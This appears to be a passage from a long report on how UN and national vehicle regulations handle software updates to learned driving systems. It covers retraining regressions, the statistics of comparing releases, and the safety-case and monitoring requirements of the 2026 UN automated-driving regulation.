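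Japan also asked whether a manufacturer can make an update that affects an approval at all if the regulation behind that approval has no provisions on software identification. Many UN regulations still have none.

### Writing the number into other regulations

The common definitions are in Annex 7 of the Consolidated Resolution on the Construction of Vehicles (R.E.3), which WP.29 maintains for use across its regulations. WP.29 unanimously adopted a revised annex in November 2025, but the resolution does not bind manufacturers until a regulation refers to it. WP.29 therefore urged its working parties to amend the relevant regulations "at the earliest convenience", according to GlobalAutoRegs.

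The request set no deadline. According to GlobalAutoRegs, when France presented it to the working party on noise and tyres in February 2026, OICA doubted that adding RXSWIN provisions to each regulation would have much value and warned of circular references to Regulation 156. France's representative added that similar work was under way on EU legislation.

The largest package would amend thirteen regulations at once and allow separate approvals for new and registered cars. The package, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026), would also require manufacturers to give the technical service information on the hardware and software that influence performance, to accompany the test reports. It would add entries to the approval forms for the RXSWIN and for whether the vehicle stores it. A version from early September adds that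 the manufacturer's information must let the technical service uniquely identify the hardware and software configuration.

That last requirement could be more useful for learned systems than the RXSWIN. At present, a test report may describe a steering system without establishing exactly which software the technical service tested. If the report identified the software configuration, an authority could later determine whether a given release was the version tested or a later one that nobody outside the company had driven.

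GRVA did not adopt the package at its September 2026 session. It asked its secretariat to issue the amended text as an official document for the next session. The changes would then need a vote in WP.29 and would have to pass the six-month objection period.

Some points remain in dispute. The package would require systems approved under Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) and Regulation 171 (driver control assistance) to comply with Regulation 156 in its 01 series or later. OICA and CLEPA, the parts suppliers' association, asked for that requirement to be removed, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The working group accepted most of their other changes but wanted new wording on whether the requirement should apply. The Netherlands was concerned about the effects of multiple approvals and about when a vehicle counts as discontinued.

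In June 2026, the working party on noise and tyres proposed similar provisions for six further regulations, on subjects such as vehicle noise and tyre-pressure monitoring (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 51, 64, 138, 141, 142*, 2026). In March, the United Kingdom had proposed a supplement on the use of RXSWINs for event data recorders, which store data from the moments around a crash.

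These amendments would make it easier to find out which software a car has and which approval covers it, but they would not change the six questions or who answers them. The group's draft terms of reference, which run to November 2029, do mention a possible "classification of update categories". A fixed list of categories could leave less to the manufacturer's judgement.

### Who decides in China, Japan and the United States

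China already sorts wireless updates in roughly this way. Guidance from its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology in 2021 required manufacturers to file wireless updates with the ministry before sending them. If an update changes technical parameters relating to safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection, the manufacturer must first submit the change to the ministry. Manufacturers may not add or update an automated driving function online without the ministry's approval.

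In February 2025 the ministry and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees recalls, tightened these arrangements in a joint notice on connected vehicles. The notice covers market access, recalls and wireless updates, and in it the regulators warn manufacturers against using updates to conceal defects. China also has a mandatory national standard, GB 44496-2024, which, like Regulation 156, sets requirements for both the update management system and the vehicle. It has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026, and existing types have until early 2028 to comply.

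The Chinese system differs from the UN one in two ways that matter for learned software. First, the government receives a filing even for an update that the manufacturer considers irrelevant to any approval, so it at least knows that the new release exists. Second, whether an automated-driving update needs approval depends on the kind of function, so a company that retrains such a system cannot avoid needing the ministry's approval by arguing that the old test results still hold. Driver assistance, where the human remains responsible, falls outside the strictest category. However, the ministry may have to consider many small changes, and a filing alone does not show that anyone has tested the release.

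Japan applies Regulation 156 and also has its own permission system. In the timetable Zastrow gave in 2021, the regulation became mandatory for highly automated vehicles in 2020 and for new types with wireless updates in July 2022, and it was to reach newly registered vehicles without wireless updates in May 2026. The domestic system, set out in Article 99-3 of the Road Transport Vehicle Act, took effect in November 2020. It requires anyone who intends to carry out certain program modifications on vehicles in use, or to supply the programs for them, to first get permission from the transport minister.

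To get permission, an applicant must show that it has the ability and organisation to manage such modifications properly, which is close to what a SUMS audit examines. It must also show that the modified vehicle will meet the safety standards.

Japanese law also differs by focusing on modifications that could cause a vehicle to stop meeting the safety standards if the program were unsuitable, although the ministry specifies by ordinance which modifications count. Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer assesses what the update will change, and a manufacturer that is confident in its work can honestly answer "nothing relevant". The Japanese wording directs attention to what would happen if the manufacturer were wrong. A retrained steering model could certainly make the car unsafe if it were unsuitable, whatever the manufacturer believes about that release.

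In the United States, self-certification extends to updates. The manufacturer decides whether a car with the new software still meets the federal standards, and it can send the update without asking NHTSA or filing anything like the Chinese notification. However, it may not knowingly make inoperative any equipment that was installed to meet a federal safety standard, and an update that repairs a safety defect is subject to the recall rules. NHTSA enforces these rules after the software is already in the cars.

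## What retraining changes in a learned policy and how to measure it

These arrangements all depend on someone being able to tell what an update will change. An engineer can usually work that out from the design of hand-written code. After retraining a driving model, however, the manufacturer mostly has to run the new release and compare its driving with the old one's, which can take far more driving than a release schedule of a few weeks allows. The model also has to stay fixed during testing, a condition UN delegates have been discussing since at least 2021.

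### Frozen releases and on-board learning

New weights that a manufacturer sends out in a package count as a software update under Regulation 156. The weights stay fixed until the next release, so every car that installs the package runs the same model, and the authority can learn something about all these cars by testing one.

On-board learning involves no update package. If a car adjusts its own steering model every night from the day's driving, it also performs no "execution", which the UN text defines as installing and activating an update "that has been downloaded". Nothing therefore triggers the manufacturer's duties to classify an update, record it and inform the user.

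The manufacturer must also be able to check that the software on an approved component matches its register. After the learning car's first night of learning, the hash of its weights would no longer match. The regulation could be read as not covering on-board learning, or as making it impractical in approved systems, though the drafters probably intended neither.

Testing is the bigger obstacle, because if 100,000 cars each learned from their own journeys, they would soon be running 100,000 different models, and a technical service that tested one would know little about the rest. A manufacturer can get much of the same benefit by collecting recordings from its cars, retraining the model centrally and sending every car the same release.

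### The 2023 debate and the guidance that followed

By early 2021, a speaker had told GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, that continuous learning in the individual vehicle, as opposed to the fleet, was an issue for regulators, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In September 2022 the carmakers' association OICA supported the view that any new version of approval-relevant AI software was subject to approval under Regulation 156 before deployment, according to the session report with UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Taken literally, this goes further than the regulation, which lets the manufacturer decide first whether an update affects an approval.

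The fullest discussion took place in May 2023 and concerned CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023). OICA argued that the existing vehicle regulations still worked for machine learning as carmakers then used it. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, praised the paper for describing the good practice of developing software, testing it, freezing it and only then deploying it. France's expert welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it, but noted that the technology changes over time and that its results are not always repeatable.

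Japan's expert raised possible concerns about the technology after deployment. Freezing the model does not remove these concerns, because it can still encounter new road layouts and kinds of vehicle. The European Commission's expert thought in-service monitoring could be beneficial. The ITU expert advised GRVA to consider a general ban on online learning, the delegates' usual term for on-board learning. He also warned that updates to map data could harm driver assistance and automated driving. A manufacturer may therefore change how a car drives by updating its map data, without changing the model's weights.

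The debate led to a draft resolution with guidance, which is much weaker than a ban. OICA presented the draft later the same week. Germany's expert asked whether recommendations would be too weak, and the United Kingdom's expert suggested adding provisions on training data. In September, GRVA agreed to send its parent body, WP.29, a version revised after comments from several governments, according to the report accompanying *Proposal amendment to the draft resolution with guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (CLEPA, OICA and FIA Foundation, 2023).

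The draft then lost status at almost every step. In January 2024 GRVA replaced the word "resolution" in the title with "guidance document". In March Canada and the European Commission felt that it needed no endorsement. WP.29 adopted it in June as UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). It recommends validating AI systems before deployment and states that updates "shall not significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification". This is sensible, but it leaves open how to establish that a retrained model has not changed significantly.

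The United Kingdom raised the problem again in November 2024. Several UN regulations, including those on braking and steering, require a functional safety assessment, but UNECE had no framework for assessing AI within a safety-critical system, according to the session report and DfT's *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024). The Dutch representative called Regulations 155 and 156 useful precedents, citing the importance of audits. The United States thought a full regulatory framework would be premature.

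WP.29 set up an informal group on AI in March 2025. A year later, Sweden's representative said someone still needed to clarify how authorities and technical services should assess AI, according to UNECE's *AI informal group*. The group's work in 2026 has included a catalogue of risks, to which the United Kingdom proposed adding "ineffective change management" for AI, and a draft reference document from April says current rules may need to be evaluated to address AI-specific testing and updating, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

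### How new data changes behaviour elsewhere

Freezing a model gives the authority a fixed version to test, but retraining may change any of the model's behavior before the next version is frozen.

Take the manufacturer that retrains its model on recordings of cyclists. Let w stand for all the model's weights and L(w) for its average error on those recordings. One training step moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

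w′ = w − η∇L(w)

Here η is a small step size, and ∇L(w) lists how strongly the error depends on each weight. Now take a pedestrian scene x that is not in the new recordings. If f(x; w) is the model's steering or braking output in that scene, the step changes it by approximately

f(x; w′) − f(x; w) ≈ −η ∇f(x; w) · ∇L(w)

The product on the right multiplies how much each weight matters for pedestrians by how much it matters for cyclists, then adds up the results. If separate software handled pedestrians and cyclists, no weight would matter for both, and the product would be exactly zero. In an end-to-end model, nearly all the weights affect both, so the product is rarely zero, and its sign can differ from one pedestrian scene to the next. Retraining may involve many thousands of such steps.

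The shared weights are also why retraining is useful, since a model that learns to notice a bicycle wheel behind a parked van may get better at noticing pushchairs. However, they make it unhelpful to assess an update's impact component by component. For every release, an engineer would correctly find that all functions depend on the changed part, which doesn't help in deciding what to test.

Ordinary training does not ensure that a new release still handles the cases the old one handled well. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that the usual objective reduces the probability of error over all samples without constraining the model's behaviour on any specific one. Training can therefore fix some errors and introduce others, as long as the average improves.

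### Better on average and worse in places

Suppose a manufacturer keeps a library of 10,000 test scenarios. The old release passes 90% of them and the new one passes 92%. On the totals alone, the new release looks safer. The scenario-by-scenario results might be:

| | New release passes | New release fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old release passes | 8,600 | 400 |
| Old release fails | 600 | 400 |

Retraining has fixed 600 scenarios, or 6% of the library, and broken 400, or 4%, so half of the new release's 800 failures are regressions. A release that fixed 200 scenarios and broke none would also score 92%, but most engineers would much rather ship that one. The totals also don't measure severity. Retraining could have fixed clumsy lane changes and introduced late braking for pedestrians.

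Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate to measure this in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). A "negative flip" is a test case that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong, and the rate is the share of all test cases that flip this way. In the example it is 4%. Negative flips can still occur when the new model has more training data, and *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) uses the same measure for models trained on more data than their predecessors.

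Researchers have since tried to prevent negative flips through distillation, in which the new model learns partly by imitating another model's outputs, and by combining several models in an ensemble. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a stricter formulation by Xie and colleagues, who set a limit on the negative flip rate, possibly zero, and then relaxed it into joint training with a distillation term. In practice this lowers the rate but does not guarantee that it stays within the limit, especially for cases outside the test set.

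The measure needs some adaptation for driving because a car can pass a cyclist safely in many ways, whereas a picture of a dog has one correct label. The manufacturer has to define success for each scenario, for example by setting a minimum gap, and the number of flips will depend partly on where it sets that limit.

### Experiments with retrained robots and cars

Researchers call it forgetting when a model loses an ability across a whole class of tasks. Some of the clearest recent examples come from robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) describes training such a model on expert demonstrations of new tasks and running 50 trials per task. The model reached 93% success on the new tasks, but its success rate on the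 tasks it already knew fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, and to zero on six of them.

The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old training data with the new. *RECALL* (2026) compared training with and without replay on new demonstrations collected to help a robot policy recover from failures. The best version trained on the new data alone succeeded in 28.4% of all trials, compared with 72.4% with replay. On tasks the policy was supposed to retain, the success rates were 56.4% without replay and 95.6% with it. Without replay, the policy succeeded in only 0.4% of trials even on the tasks for which the researchers had collected the new data, compared with 49.2% with replay.

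Forgetting is not inevitable, however. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) argues that large pretrained policies retain old skills better than one might expect. This may well be compatible with the findings of forgetting, since forgetting depends on the data mix and training method as well as the model. The manufacturer's choice of retraining data is therefore one of the most informative things for an auditor to examine, although Regulation 156 does not require the manufacturer to record it.

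In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt real street scenes in a simulator and added a pedestrian stepping out from behind a vehicle. They retrained several driving models over five rounds, each time making more training scenes of the kind the model still failed. They also kept a separate set of test scenes, which they did not use for any decision during retraining.

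The researchers first tested the models in open loop, where a model sees images from a drive that someone else controls and proposes a path, but its proposals do not affect what it sees next. After retraining, the share of collision-free plans from one model, AutoVLA, rose from 26.1% to 57.9% on this test. Its error on the original driving data even fell by 13.2%. They then tested it in closed loop, where each action determines the next image. The retrained version hit the pedestrian in 74.9% of episodes, compared with 35.6% for the original.

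A manufacturer that looked only at the first test would have released a model that hit pedestrians twice as often. Small errors probably matter more in closed loop because each one leaves the car in a slightly different place, which may make the next decision harder. Two further rounds of closed-loop training reduced the collision rate to 12.3%.

Luo and colleagues also taught two of the models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, a second skill, stopping at stop signs, while replaying some earlier data. Both kept the pedestrian skill fairly well, with collision-free plans falling from 57.9% to 56.9% in AutoVLA and from 76.5% to 73.3% in ReCogDrive. But both stopped at the line less reliably than versions trained on that skill from the start. AutoVLA stopped correctly in 59.9% of cases, compared with 89.7% for the version trained on stopping from the start.

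A model that scores well at one stage of training may score worse after the next. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving*, trained four driving models by imitation, then gave all four the same further training by trial and error. The model with the best imitation score fell from 87.5 to 86.7 out of 100, while the one with the lowest rose from 86.4 to 90.3. The manufacturer therefore has to test the final release, because results from an earlier stage of the same training run may be misleading.

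The same researchers collected 658 difficult scenes in which an early version of their model had failed all five attempts. The standard method of further training fixed 367 of these failures, and the researchers' own method fixed 440. These scenes cannot show regressions from the early version, because it had failed in all of them. A manufacturer that tests a new release mainly on the old release's known failures can miss regressions for the same reason.

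A release can behave differently even if it uses no new training data. Manufacturers often shrink a model to run on the car's computer by removing parts of the network or storing its numbers less precisely. In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) removed more than 90% of the weights from a small driving model. The smaller model failed all five driving tasks in a simulated toy town, but passed all five after it was retrained to imitate the original.

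They then converted the repaired model to 8-bit whole numbers. One method produced a car that stopped at the stop sign but often never set off again. Another produced a car that drove through the stop sign in 11 of 16 episodes. The car that ran the stop sign scored better than the one that froze on a measure of how closely each model's actions matched the original's. The experiment used one tiny model and eight runs per task, so full-sized cars may behave differently, but it gives a good reason to test the compressed version that customers will receive.

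### How far a release would have to drive

The most direct way to compare two releases is to drive both on real roads and count the crashes. Crashes are rare, so this requires driving an enormous distance.

Suppose first that a new release drives n kilometres without a crash. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate r per kilometre, the probability of seeing none is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

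e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

After 1 million crash-free kilometres, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three crashes per million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million, the release needs 3 million kilometres without a crash. For an event that happens once in 100 million kilometres, the required distance is 300 million kilometres without such an event. Irfan and colleagues note that Kalra and Paddock estimated such distances for automated vehicles in 2016 and found that road testing alone could not affordably cover them.

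Comparing two releases is even harder. Suppose the old release crashes once per million kilometres and the manufacturer wants to know whether the new one crashes 20% more often. The manufacturer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (a one-sided 5% test) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise. Each release drives n million kilometres.

1. The old release should have about n crashes and the new one 1.2n, a difference of 0.2n.
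2. Chance alone makes that difference vary with a standard deviation of √(n + 1.2n) = √(2.2n).
3. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the observed difference must exceed 1.645 standard deviations. To get past that threshold 80% of the time, the expected difference must be another 0.842 standard deviations higher, which makes 2.487 in total.
4. Setting 0.2n = 2.487 × √(2.2n) gives n = 2.487² × 2.2 / 0.2², or about 340.

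Each release would therefore have to drive about 340 million kilometres. If the manufacturer already knew the old release's crash rate precisely, the new release would still need about 165 million. The distance depends strongly on how small a deterioration the manufacturer wants to detect:

| Rise in crash rate | Distance for each release |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1,300 million km |
| 20% | 340 million km |
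| 50% | 62 million km |
| 100% | 19 million km |

A test fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 300 km a day, would take about three years to cover 340 million kilometres. A fleet of 100,000 customers' cars, each driving 40 km a day, would take 85 days, but a manufacturer with monthly releases would have replaced the software at least twice by then. Testing on customers' cars would also expose the customers to the risk being measured. If the new release were 20% worse, they would have about 68 more crashes over that distance than with the old one.

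Small deteriorations can also add up. If each of twelve monthly releases crashed 5% more often than the one before, the last would crash 80% more often than the release that the authority originally tested. Detecting a single 5% increase would take about 5 billion kilometres of driving per release, so every monthly comparison would probably look fine. A manufacturer can reduce this danger by comparing each release with the originally approved one as well as with its predecessor. Irfan and colleagues similarly judged every compressed version against the original model.

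### Cheaper comparisons and what they assume

Manufacturers need faster methods. Each of these methods replaces some driving with an assumption, and retraining can undermine several of those assumptions.

The most useful method is probably paired scenario replay, in which both releases face the same scenarios from the same starting conditions. Only scenarios that one release passes and the other fails affect the comparison. In the 90% and 92% example, detecting the two-point improvement would take about 2,500 scenarios per release if each release faced different ones, but about 1,500 if both faced the same ones. If retraining had fixed 2.5% of scenarios and broken 0.5%, 460 would be enough. Pairing therefore reduces the number of scenarios needed most when the releases behave similarly.

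Unlike comparing two crash rates, pairing also shows which scenarios got worse, so an engineer can watch the 400 regressions and decide whether any should block the release. The rule of three applies here too, so if 3,000 randomly chosen scenarios produce no regression, the true regression rate is probably below 0.1%. That bound holds only for scenarios like those in the library, which are situations somebody has recorded or imagined. The library also loses value as a test once the manufacturer retrains on its scenarios. Some models give different results on repeated runs, so the manufacturer should run the old release against itself to see how many flips occur by chance.

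Another weakness of replaying recorded drives is that once the new release brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the recording no longer shows what its cameras would have seen or how other drivers would have reacted. A simulator can generate the missing images and reactions, but using it assumes that they are realistic enough. Luo and colleagues tested two versions of ReCogDrive in simulation and on a test track with a full-size car and a dummy pedestrian. In simulation, the version with extra closed-loop training passed safely in 85.9% of episodes, against 42.9% for the version without it. On the track, the version with extra training did worse, with two safe runs out of five against four out of five.

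Five runs are weak evidence, because if the two versions were equally safe, a result at least this lopsided in the same direction would still occur about a quarter of the time. But the track results did not support the large advantage seen in the simulator, and the researchers suggest that the way the extra training weighted the first moment of each plan may be the cause. The 2026 UN regulation on automated driving has rules on when a simulation is credible enough to rely on.

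Simulation also lets testers run dangerous scenarios more often than they occur on the road and correct for this afterwards. If a scenario is 100 times as common in the test as in traffic, each crash in it counts as one-hundredth of a crash. This can greatly reduce the driving needed, but the testers have to know how common the scenario is in traffic. If they think that children run out between parked cars once in 100,000 km and the true figure is once in 20,000 km, they will underestimate the rate of those crashes by a factor of five.

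Counting surrogate events, such as hard braking or near misses, instead of crashes also reduces the distance needed. If near misses happen once per 1,000 km, the calculation above gives 340,000 km per release instead of 340 million. This assumes that near misses and crashes rise and fall together from one release to the next, but they may not if retraining changes the driving style. A release that drives more timidly could brake hard less often but be hit from behind more often.

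Even collision rates can be misleading if testers measure nothing else. In the pedestrian simulations by Luo and colleagues, a third model, LAW, had no collisions before retraining because it barely moved. They also tried retraining ReCogDrive without control scenes, in which the parked vehicle is there but no pedestrian appears. The share of collision-free plans rose from 75.1% to 94.4%, but the model had learned to brake indiscriminately. The testers noticed only because they also measured its progress in the control scenes, which fell by two-thirds.

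Robot makers can usually run real trials, since a dropped parcel does little harm, and a sequential test can greatly reduce the number they need. Suppose the warehouse robot's old release fails 5% of picks, and its maker wants to reject a new release that fails 10%. With the same error rates as before, a fixed-length test needs about 150 picks. In a sequential test, the maker keeps a running score, adding 0.693 for each failure and subtracting 0.054 for each success. Each change is the logarithm of the outcome's probability at a 10% failure rate divided by its probability at 5%. The maker rejects the release if the score reaches 2.77 and accepts it if the score falls to −1.56.

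Four failures in a row are enough for rejection, and 29 successes in a row are enough for acceptance. On average, the test ends after roughly 80 or 90 picks. If the old release's failure rate is also uncertain, the maker can run both releases on the same parcels and apply a similar test to the cases where only one fails. The trials must be independent, conditions must stay the same, and the maker must fix the stopping rule beforehand. A maker who applies an ordinary 5% test after every pick and stops at the first significant result will reject good releases far more than 5% of the time.

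Cars can try out a new release in traffic without letting it drive. In shadow running, the new model receives live sensor data and calculates what it would do, while the old release or a human controls the car. The manufacturer collects the cases in which the two disagree. If the car has enough spare computing power, this exposes the new release to real weather and road users at little risk. But the new model never has to deal with the consequences of its own decisions, so shadow running is an open-loop test. AutoVLA did much better on one such test while its actual driving got much worse. Shadow running can reveal that a release fails to notice a cyclist, but it is less informative about how the car would drive through a junction after entering it slightly too fast.

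A staged release limits how many customers' cars the new software drives at first. Regulation 156 makes this fairly easy to organise, because the manufacturer must already be able to identify the individual cars due for an update. Suppose a manufacturer with a million cars sends the release to 1% of them, and each drives 40 km a day. In a week they cover 2.8 million km and should have about three crashes at the old rate. The manufacturer could reliably detect a crash rate more than three times the old one, but it would have almost no chance of noticing a 20% rise.

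The first group also has to resemble the rest of the fleet. Volunteers may watch the road more carefully than ordinary owners, and a release that does well in June may never have been used in snow. Choosing the cars at random, and comparing them over the same weeks with cars still on the old release, removes much of this bias. If the first group shows a problem, the manufacturer can immediately stop sending the release to more cars. The 10,000 cars that already have it can go back to the old release only if the manufacturer has built in that ability, which Regulation 156 does not require.

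## The 2026 UN regulation on automated driving systems

Regulation 156 lets the manufacturer choose among these methods and decide when it has tested enough. WP.29 adopted two further regulations in June 2026, both for vehicles that drive themselves. Before granting a type approval under UN Regulation No. 185, an authority also examines how the vehicle drives and why the manufacturer thinks it is safe. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) sets very similar requirements under the 1998 Agreement.

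Both concern automated driving systems (ADS), which do the whole driving task while active. Systems that need a supervising driver, such as the Tesla system approved in the Netherlands, come under other rules. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report with GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The authority therefore sees far more evidence about driving than it would under Regulation 156, but it still has few numerical criteria to judge that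 evidence by.

### Legal status

In early December 2026, Regulation 185 was still legally a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement of the text on 30 July. It will enter into force when the usual six-month objection period ends, about 30 January 2027, unless roughly a dozen countries object. That seems unlikely, given how warmly delegations received the drafts. A country may accept the regulation but choose not to apply it from that date.

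GTR 26 needed no such waiting period, but it does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 Agreement is expected to start incorporating some or all of a global regulation into its own rules. A country that cannot do so tells WP.29 why in writing. China's representative said in January that her country was preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA opened a year-long consultation in July on updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety management systems and safety cases. American manufacturers can therefore expect advice on these subjects for now, rather than a binding standard.

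### The standard of driving

An ADS must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. In the draft GTR of January 2026, section 4.1.2.1 said that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", and section 4.1.2.6 required the system to comply with traffic rules. If the system cannot continue driving, it must bring the vehicle to a lower-risk state, for example by stopping on the shoulder.

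Nobody has settled how to compare a driving system with a human driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, objected that the draft did not define the baseline or specify how a manufacturer would demonstrate equivalence. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that wants strong federal rules, made much the same complaint. Guidance proposed in July describes the careful driver as a "general concept", and each manufacturer would be expected to explain how it has applied it, taking national differences into account.

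The benchmark is also limited for systems that change, because it compares each release with a careful human driver rather than with the previous release. Suppose a careful driver would have two crashes per million kilometres, the old release has 0.5 and a retrained one has 1.0. The retrained release crashes twice as often as the old one but still beats the benchmark. A good manufacturer would probably reject it, but an authority could not do so on the basis of the benchmark alone.

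### The safety management system

The safety management system (SMS) is the manufacturer's set of organisation-wide procedures for managing safety over the driving system's life. It covers development, testing and operation, whereas a SUMS mostly covers preparing and delivering updates.

Paragraph 8.1.5.1 of Regulation 185 covers the manufacturer's safety policy. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the points assessed include the principles behind the SMS, whether the company recognises the risks inherent in its work, whether its organisational structure is suitable, and how it engages staff in a culture of safety. Later paragraphs deal with training and communication. From the audit, the authority learns something about the organisation that will produce the evidence, but nothing yet about any particular release.

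Some of the draft guidance would make this a fairly light check. One proposal from July 2026 would drop the expectation that the company actively develops and maintains competence through structured training, and the auditor would instead check that training plans exist and are maintained. Another would refer to the existence of communication channels instead of "effective communication channels". The drafters were trying to streamline the text, but an auditor who only confirms that a training plan exists learns little about whether the engineers would recognise a misleading test result.

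The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected to regulating internal procedures at all, arguing that "Process regulation does not establish a safety performance floor". This is fair, because two companies with equally good procedures can produce driving systems of very different quality. However, the Alliance also opposed several of the draft's performance requirements because nobody could measure them objectively, and it accepted that a measurable human benchmark is still a research problem. Regulation 185 is meant to address this by requiring evidence about the particular system as well as the organisation.

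### Simulation, track and road tests

That evidence comes from virtual, track and real-world tests, as described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The manufacturer in the earlier example might simulate thousands of encounters with cyclists at different speeds and angles, reproduce a few dozen on a track with a dummy, and then test the release in traffic. If the track results match the simulated ones, the manufacturer has some reason to trust the simulations it did not repeat on the track.

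An annex to the regulation describes how other road users may behave, which manufacturers can all use in their scenarios. It lists animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. Some experts wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question until July.

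The most detailed testing rules concern whether a simulation is credible. The Alliance called section 5.2.1 of the draft GTR "extremely prescriptive" because it covered the qualifications of individuals working on the simulation tools. In December 2025, OICA proposed clearer wording on personnel information and on retention of the data used to validate simulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. The drafting group then left the agreed text on data retention out of the version it submitted for the June vote. GRVA's experts noticed the omission in May and prepared corrections.

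The retained data could be useful after a system is retrained. Suppose the old release always kept two metres from cyclists and the manufacturer checked its simulator against track runs at that distance. If the new release passes at one metre, those runs are poor evidence that the simulator is accurate for such close passes. An authority with the validation data could notice this and ask for new track tests. The results from Luo and colleagues support doing so, because their test-track runs failed to confirm a large improvement seen in simulation.

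How much testing is enough remains open. The Alliance complained that the draft set no clear benchmark for sufficient validation, so the obligation to test had no defined end, and it wanted requirements scaled to risk. The European Commission's plan for further work on testing, from October 2026, lists generating evidence for safety cases among the items that need more thought.

### The safety case

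The manufacturer brings its evidence together in a safety case. The law firm Sidley describes this in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. Each safety case covers a particular driving feature and the conditions it was designed for, known as its operational design domain. A feature for motorways would need a different argument from one for city streets.

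For the retrained system, the main claim might be that it drives without unreasonable risk on city streets at up to 50 km/h. One of the claims beneath it would be that the system brakes in time for cyclists coming out of side streets. To support this, the manufacturer would argue that:

- its scenarios cover the speeds, angles and obstructed views that the system will meet
- its simulator reproduces them accurately enough
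- the remaining failures are rare enough, and mild enough, to accept

Scenario results, track comparisons and road data would then support each of these points. A reviewer can challenge each point separately, for instance by asking what happens when rain hides the cyclist's wheels.

This is a considerable improvement on Regulation 156, which requires only confirmation of a pass. The manufacturer in the earlier example tested only the cyclist cases it set out to fix. If its safety case also makes claims about pedestrians, it needs either pedestrian results from the new release or a convincing reason why the old results still apply. The reviewer may still have no failure rate to cite from the regulation, but can now see what evidence is missing.

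The regulation's approach depends on someone competent reviewing the safety case. Consumer Reports warned that, without independent assessment, safety cases in the United States could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The risk is smaller where an authority must first approve the system, but it remains if the authority lacks people who understand learned driving systems.

### What the authority checks

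Regulation 185 sets out requirements in sections 6 and 7 and the authority's assessment in section 8. The authority reviews the safety management system (SMS) and the safety case, and it can run its own confirmatory tests.

The authority can run only a small number of confirmatory tests, so passing all of them is weak evidence that the failure rate is as low as claimed. For example, a safety case might claim that the system fails at most one scenario in 1,000 when it actually fails one in 50. The system would still have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of passing 50 scenarios picked at random.

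The authority can learn more by testing the manufacturer's methods. It could choose track scenarios in which the simulator predicts that the car will narrowly avoid a crash, and see whether the car behaves as predicted. One clear mismatch would cast doubt on many of the simulated results in the safety case. Such spot checks do not require testers to assess an ADS across the full range of complex situations, which the Alliance doubted third parties have the technical capacity to do.

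Section 8 also needs some revision. In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in sections 6 and 7 have no matching assessment, and some assessments have no matching requirement. It asked whether to align section 8 with the other sections, simplify it, leave it unchanged or remove it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Because of the missing assessments, an authority might approve a system without a defined way to check that it meets one of the requirements.

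### Monitoring on the road

The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles after sale and report what happens, known as in-service monitoring and reporting (ISMR). According to Consumer Reports, the draft GTR required timely notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on broader trends. Regulation 156 has no comparable requirement to report how updated vehicles drive.

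Under the draft's thresholds, an injury that needed medical attention could be reportable, as could damage that required a tow truck. The Alliance objected that the first threshold might include somebody who bought a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a trivial knock could disable a sensor and lead to a tow. These objections are reasonable, but minor collisions are more common than serious ones, so low thresholds may let an authority see a regression in a learned system sooner.

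Collision counts are hard to interpret without the distance driven, so Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to require reporting of miles driven with the ADS engaged in any American rule that draws on the GTR. If a system is updated often, the manufacturer should report that mileage separately for each release. Otherwise, a quarterly average could hide a bad release that ran on a tenth of the fleet for three weeks.

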